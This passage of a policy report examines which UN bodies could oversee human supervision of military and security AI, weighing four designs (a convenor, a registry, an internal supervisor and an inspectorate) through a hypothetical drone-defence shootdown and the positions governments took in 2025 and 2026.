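The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. Its head, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped pay for it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States thus helped fund a UN centre on military AI the same summer it skipped the UN's talks on the subject. This may be because governments find research less threatening than negotiation, since a study cannot commit them to anything.

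Geiss announced three projects in October: a forum on military AI for people from every relevant sector, voluntary guidelines for companies, and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. The guidelines could matter for supervision because, as Geiss said, companies' design decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and predictable. For instance, the engineers who design the screen largely decide whether an officer can see how old a database entry is. But voluntary guidelines depend on customers asking for them, and the armed forces that most need them may not ask.

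Geiss also said that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", and that it is hard to tell when people lose control. UNIDIR is better placed than ODET to study that question because weapons are its subject. Money from the nuclear powers gives the centre access to them, but also puts the centre's independence at risk if its findings embarrass one of them.

#### Human rights and counter-terrorism

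The UN human rights office can report publicly on how any state treats people, in war or in peace. Its 2021 report on privacy recommended a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk ones (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). These recommendations go further than anything in Gill's interview and bear directly on police cameras and border surveillance. However, states are not obliged to follow them, and the office normally needs a state's consent to work on its territory.

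The UN has two main counter-terrorism bodies. The Office of Counter-Terrorism coordinates the UN's counter-terrorism work and helps states build their own capacity. A separate directorate assesses how states carry out the Security Council's resolutions on terrorism, and visits them with their agreement. Those visits are probably the closest the UN comes to inspecting police and border agencies, although the assessors examine counter-terrorism measures in general rather than the supervision of AI.

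#### Which mandates exclude military uses

The mandates of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are generally understood to exclude military uses. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss it. The Assembly has kept its resolutions on the peaceful uses of AI separate from those on military AI, and both bodies fall under the resolutions on peaceful uses.

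Debate does not strictly separate civilian from military AI. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres warned that chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Raising the subject in a speech does not give the panel a mandate to investigate Maven.

Excluding military uses also leaves much security work within the panel's remit, such as police face recognition, a civilian border agency's surveillance towers and a hospital's cyber defences. The panel could therefore assess how often human reviewers catch these systems' errors, and many of its findings about tired or hurried reviewers would apply to soldiers too.

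ODET's five functions do not mention military uses. They leave Gill free to talk about weapons but assign him no work on them.

| Body | Work on AI | Military uses | Strongest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODET | Advice, coordination and dialogue | Not mentioned in its functions | Access to the Secretary-General |
| Office for Disarmament Affairs | Support for states' talks | Central to its work | Organising talks and recording them |
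| UNIDIR | Research and voluntary guidelines | Central to its work | Expertise and contact with armed forces and companies |
| Human rights office | Reports on harm to rights | Included where they affect human rights | Public criticism of a state |
| Counter-terrorism bodies | Help and assessments for states | Only as part of counter-terrorism | Visits that the state has agreed to |
| Scientific Panel | Assessments of evidence | Generally understood to be excluded | Scientific authority |
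| Global Dialogue | Discussion among governments and others | Generally understood to be excluded | Public attention |

No body in the table can compel a state to show that a person really supervised an operation. The division of labour also makes it easy for a case to go unaddressed. If an army lends its targeting software to a border force, the disarmament office, the human rights office and ODET could each take an interest but reasonably expect one of the others to lead.

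### A new Secretary-General in January 2027

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. The Council recommends a candidate for the Assembly to appoint, and any of the five permanent members can block a recommendation. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, 11 of the 15 members supported the UN trade chief, Rebeca Grynspan, but two permanent members opposed her, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Eight members supported the Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh, and one permanent member opposed her.

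The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a new secretary-general (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to act as caretaker. A caretaker would probably avoid new initiatives and leave senior posts as they are, so ODET might just continue its existing projects in the first months of 2027.

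A new Secretary-General could replace Gill. A successor with no background in arms control might say much less about weapons, because ODET's functions don't require its head to discuss them. The Secretary-General also proposes the budget and decides how much attention to give the office's advice.

Guterres's own advocacy may be the greater loss to supporters of a treaty. In 2019 he called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", and he has pressed for a ban ever since. His successor does not have to take the same position. Russia and the United States, which resisted binding rules in Geneva, can each veto a candidate, so candidates have a reason to be cautious on the subject.

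Hickok and colleagues want the next Secretary-General to build on the initiatives that Guterres announced at the July dialogue, which include a pledge on child safety, a fund for AI and a network to help countries develop their skills. These initiatives concern civilian AI, so a successor could carry out all of them without addressing the supervision of security operations.

The five functions will not change when a new Secretary-General takes office, because the General Assembly set them. States can reconsider them in 2027, at the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. They could give ODET a task on police and border AI, or state explicitly that military uses are outside its mandate.

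## How a UN oversight office could work in practice

If states want the UN to do more than advise and coordinate, they will have to decide how much power to give it. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that a framework for managing AI risks needs "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was speaking about advanced AI in general and wanted states to build on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, whose mandates are understood to exclude military uses. In the same speech, he asked separately for human control over the use of force. His call for oversight therefore does not propose inspecting armies or specify what a UN oversight office would do.

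The table sets out four designs, from the weakest to the strongest. The staff numbers are rough estimates.

| Design | Legal basis | Staff | Information | Powers | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor that publishes model rules | ODET's present functions; for weapons, preferably a new Assembly mandate | 6 | Public documents and whatever guests share | Invites and publishes | States praise the rules and ignore them |
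| Registry of policies and incidents | An Assembly resolution | 15 | Whatever states choose to file | Asks questions and publishes the gaps | Honest states look worst |
| Supervisor of the UN's own AI | The Secretary-General's authority over UN staff and missions | 30 | Logs and staff of UN missions | Approves, suspends and gives orders | The UN protects itself |
| Inspectorate | A treaty, or a Security Council decision about one country | Several hundred | Sites, logs, software and interviews | Enters, examines and reports | The most important states stay out |

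### A convenor that publishes model rules

A convenor would bring together officers, police, companies and researchers to write rules that any government could copy, such as a list of what a log of human approvals must contain. The UN's trade law commission already works like this. More than 80 countries have voluntarily based their arbitration laws on a model it adopted in 1985.

Those countries had a reason to copy the model, because foreign companies prefer to do business under laws they know. An army gains little from having the same review rules as its enemy, but allies who exchange target data gain more, since an officer who receives a target from another country's headquarters needs to know whether anyone there checked it. Border forces that share watchlists are in a similar position, so shared data is probably the best place for a convenor to start.

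The convenor would also have to decide whether states must approve its rules. Guterres's 2025 report on military AI, based on views UNODA gathered from governments, records that some states consider "meaningful human control" insufficiently defined and that several oppose the whole concept of norms for responsible use because it lacks consensus. Rules that needed every state's approval would probably end up as thin as the Geneva text. If the convenor instead published the rules in the names of the experts who wrote them, they would carry less authority but could include a specific number of minutes for reviewing a target.

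The Security Council may be one audience for such rules. In March 2026, Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security (*Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026). A group with that remit first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

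### A registry of policies and incidents

The General Assembly could create an AI registry by resolution, as it did for the arms trade in 1991. For the arms registry, the UN asks states each year to report the tanks, warplanes and other major weapons they have imported or exported. More than 120 states reported in the peak years around 2001, but the number later fell by about half. For an AI registry, states would report their policies on human supervision and describe any incident in which supervision failed.

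States would find it easier to file their policies, many of which are already public, than to report incidents. Suppose one army reports 12 mistaken engagements in a year and its neighbour reports none. The neighbour may have better reviewers, fewer operations or nobody who looks for mistakes, but journalists will write about the army that reported 12, which may lead it to report fewer the next year. The registry could counter this by also collecting the number of recommendations the reviewers handled. It could also list incidents from credible public sources, with a space for the state's reply. The entry for the Minab strike would still lack the Pentagon's findings.

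American aviation has a good system for near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. A UN registry could likewise accept reports in confidence and publish only the type of system and what went wrong. This would produce more information but less public accountability, so it would be wrong for incidents in which people died.

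Even rivals can see the value of exchanging information. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among the developments of September 2026. But a small country that has bought the same faulty system as a great power learns nothing from a deal between two governments, while it could read about the fault in a registry.

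### A supervisor for the UN's own operations

Peacekeepers and the guards at UN buildings work under the Secretary-General, who can therefore set rules for them without a treaty. In 1999 Kofi Annan issued a bulletin, an internal order, that applied the main rules of humanitarian law to UN forces. A bulletin from the United Nations (2024) sets personal data rules for the Secretariat's activities at headquarters and elsewhere. A similar bulletin on AI could forbid missions to use any targeting system that a supervisor in New York has not approved, and could require them to log every human decision.

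The UN already has principles for its own use of AI. UNSCEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the board that brings together the heads of UN organisations, lists ten, including human autonomy and oversight. As quoted by eTrade for all, this principle requires that people can decide when and how to use a system and have "the ability to override a decision made by a system". As a rule, UN organisations must not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. UN Innovation Network's *Framework for a Model Policy on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* provides a template that each organisation can adapt to its own mandate.

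The oversight principle covers a person's power over the system better than the time they have to use it. Giving a peacekeeper an override button and eight seconds to press it arguably satisfies the wording. The phrase "as a rule" also allows exceptions, and the passage does not specify who may grant them. The principle fits air defence particularly badly. Soldiers who use software to shoot down unmanned drones may reasonably think they are not leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine, but the software could mistake an aircraft with people on board for a drone.

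Missions may soon need such systems. Global Issues shows Pakistani peacekeepers patrolling near the site of a drone attack in Abyei, a region that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. Guterres's July 2026 review of peace operations made closing the technology gap a priority.

A bulletin would not be enough to control a missile launcher, because member states supply the troops and most of their weapons, and keep the power to discipline their own soldiers. The UN would have to write the rules on approval and logging into its agreement with each country that sends equipment. Some countries would refuse to let the UN examine their software. The Secretary-General would then have to choose between accepting an unexamined system and leaving peacekeepers exposed to drones. A temporary approval with strict limits on when the system may fire would be a reasonable compromise. None of these rules would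 apply to forces that the Security Council authorises but the UN does not command.

The most likely failure is that the UN would protect itself. Peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an outbreak that killed about 10,000 people. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and it did not acknowledge its role until 2016. A supervisor who works for the Secretary-General would be under pressure to avoid embarrassing findings, so someone else has to check the supervisor. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services is the obvious choice, because it can open investigations on its own initiative and report to the General Assembly. The Assembly must also approve the appointment of its head, who serves a single five-year term.

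### An inspectorate with access rights

Inspectors would need a treaty to enter a headquarters and read its logs, unless the Security Council imposed inspections on a single country, as it did on Iraq in 1991. But each permanent member can veto inspections of itself or its allies.

Guterres has cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as evidence that states can control dangerous technologies, according to Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are the nearest models for an inspectorate.

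| | IAEA | OPCW | Inspectors of AI supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they count | Nuclear material, with 8 kg of plutonium treated as enough for a bomb | Listed chemicals and the weapons that contain them | Reviewers, approvals, review times and software versions |
| How they gain entry | Routine visits to declared sites; in many countries, access to other places at 24 hours' notice | Routine visits to declared sites; "challenge inspections" anywhere at another member's request | Whatever the treaty allows |
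| Traces of cheating | Broken seals; particles in dust | Residues in soil or blood | Gaps in the logs; perhaps nothing |

The IAEA is a poor precedent for inspecting the armed forces of great powers. In the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, its inspectors see only civilian material that the governments offer for inspection. The OPCW is a better precedent because its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But while the OPCW was verifying that a banned weapon no longer existed, an AI inspectorate would have to verify that people were using a permitted tool with enough care, which cannot be measured by weight as a chemical stockpile can.

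Software is also harder to track than nuclear material. A kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places, so inspectors can compare what goes into a plant with what comes out. An operator can copy a targeting model in minutes, show inspectors one copy and use another. The version that inspectors approve may also change the next day. A single setting can determine whether a weapon waits for approval, and an officer can turn that setting off during operations and back on before inspectors arrive.

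Secrecy is also a bigger problem here than in arms control. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile while a cover hides their design, but they can hardly judge whether an officer had enough evidence for a strike without seeing that evidence.

Software gives inspectors one advantage, because they can test an exact copy of it. They could use the copy in a locked room at the headquarters to give the unit's own reviewers blind test cases. If the unit sends out a daily code for its software as well as its logs, inspectors can also check whether the copy matches the version used on the day of a strike.

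A legal right of entry can go unused, or a state can refuse to honour it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which is one requested by another member, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty organisation's executive council can stop it. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish and may be inspected in return. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

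### A civilian aircraft shot down

Suppose soldiers guard an airfield with software that looks for drones on radar and aims a missile launcher at them. A small passenger plane approaches with 19 people on board. Its transponder, the radio that identifies it, has failed. The software labels the plane an attack drone, a soldier presses "approve" after four seconds, and a missile kills everyone on board.

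Under existing aviation law, the country where the plane came down investigates and should issue a preliminary report within 30 days. The country where the plane is registered may take part. But the investigators may work for the government whose soldiers fired. Iran investigated after its own forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. Its final report blamed a misaligned radar and an operator's mistake, and Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as inadequate. A UN office could help most with what such an inquiry may leave out, including what the software showed the soldier and how long the soldier had to question it.

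If the soldiers belong to a national force, the four offices could do the following.

| Office | Who informs it | What it can demand | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Nobody has to | Nothing | Its experts add a rule that drone defences near an airport must receive air traffic control data |
| Registry | The state, if it chooses | Nothing, though it can ask for an account | It publishes the account, or a blank, and other users of the system learn of the fault |
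| Supervisor of the UN's own AI | Nobody has to | Nothing from the state | It suspends the same software in UN missions |
| Inspectorate | The state, by a deadline in the treaty | The logs, a copy of the software, and interviews | It publishes its findings, unless the state refuses entry or has never joined |

If the soldiers are peacekeepers guarding a UN airfield, the convenor still has no right to the log, but the Secretary-General can order the mission to share it and to file a full entry with the registry. The inspectorate may have less power over the mission than over a state, because a treaty binds only its parties and the UN might not be one. The treaty's drafters would have to include UN missions explicitly.

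The internal supervisor can do much more.

1. Within an hour, the force commander stops the system and informs the head of the mission and the supervisor.
2. On the same day, the supervisor suspends the software in every UN mission that uses it.
3. The supervisor demands the log, which the equipment agreement requires the unit to store with the mission. It shows the four-second approval and that nobody had connected the system to air traffic control.
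4. The country where the plane crashed opens its aviation inquiry. UN immunity protects the mission's records, so the Secretary-General has to decide whether to hand them over, and should.
5. The Office of Internal Oversight Services investigates whether the supervisor approved the system without proper tests.
6. The soldier's own government decides whether to prosecute. The UN can send the unit home, but it cannot put the soldier on trial.
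7. The families claim compensation from the UN. The General Assembly normally caps it at $50,000 for each death.

The first three steps could prevent a second accident within a day, and they don't need any state's permission if the equipment agreement is in place. The last four depend on institutions that have reasons to judge themselves leniently. The bulletin should therefore require the UN to publish a summary of the findings by a fixed date, including how long the soldier had to decide. Otherwise the soldier who pressed the button could take the blame for the lack of a link to air traffic control.

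### What governments said in 2025 and 2026

The United States has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He said much the same at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). In September 2026 President Trump called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the General Assembly (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global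 governance".

China has been more welcoming, at least in general terms. It is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that at the September 2026 meeting China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", and China called for technology companies to submit to public oversight. Overseeing companies is different from overseeing armies, however, and there is little sign that China would let UN inspectors into a military headquarters. Like the United States, China also declined to support a call by the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries for binding safety measures.

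India's position is close to the American one on weapons but not on the UN. Its ambassador, P. Harish, told the Council in November 2026 that human judgement and oversight are essential, "taking into account the operational context and characteristics of the weapons system". This resembles the flexible American and Geneva standards. According to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026), Harish supported cooperation through the UN with due regard to national priorities, and objected to export controls and to treating poorer countries as mere consumers of AI. News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026) reports that India also wants respect for national sovereignty to remain central.

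Other governments want the Security Council to act. In the 2025 debate, Poland's president said the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for global governance to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece followed the debate with a joint statement on AI and security on 31 December 2025, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses. In 2026, Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting war and sovereignty falls within the Council's remit.

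Even modest proposals divide the UN. On 25 November 2026, an Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the organisation's role in discussions of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union both objected. Many European leaders had just called for binding AI rules, so the EU's objection can hardly have been to AI rules in general. Still, a resolution to create a registry could meet similar opposition, especially if it covered weapons.

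### The sovereignty objection

A government's first duty is to protect its people, and in a democracy voters can remove it if it fails. A UN inspector whose demands delay an air defence system is not accountable to voters and does not live where the missiles would land. Inspection would also harm honest states the most, because their accurate logs would contain real evidence of mistakes that their enemies could quote, while a dictatorship could coach its officers before the inspectors arrived. As UN members, an honest state's enemies would also help choose the inspectors and read their reports.

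In the United States, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* supports the objection and praises Kratsios for telling the UN that it will not dictate American policy. Kratsios argued in 2025 that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes AI more likely to be used "for tyranny and conquest".

Poorer countries fear that powerful ones will use oversight to keep technology from them. In the views that UNODA collected, states stressed the importance of avoiding "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" and discriminatory export controls. If an inspector reported that a small country's reviewers were badly trained, companies might stop selling it drone defences, which would make its airports less safe.

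A treaty binds only the states that join it, so accepting its inspectors is a sovereign decision. But this does not help with states that stay out, and it does not apply to inspections that the Security Council imposes.

A better reply is that other countries are sovereign too. If an army shoots down a foreign airliner or bombs a school abroad, it kills another government's citizens, so the matter is not purely domestic. This is a strong argument for a duty to explain a particular incident to the country that suffered it, but a weaker one for letting inspectors read the logs of operations that harmed nobody.

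Inspections can only partly solve the problem of dishonest states. Inspectors who choose the test cases and interview officers in private are harder to fool, but a government that can punish every witness will probably still deceive them. Reciprocal visits between neighbours may work better than a global inspectorate, because each side knows what to look for and can end the arrangement if the other cheats. In his 2025 report, Guterres encourages states to develop regional confidence-building measures for military AI, but he does not propose inspections.

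The objection is weakest against an office that supervises the UN's own missions. The United States votes on those missions' mandates and owes a share of their costs. It could reject all global governance and still insist that a peacekeeper have a link to air traffic control and more than a few seconds to decide before firing a missile near an airport.
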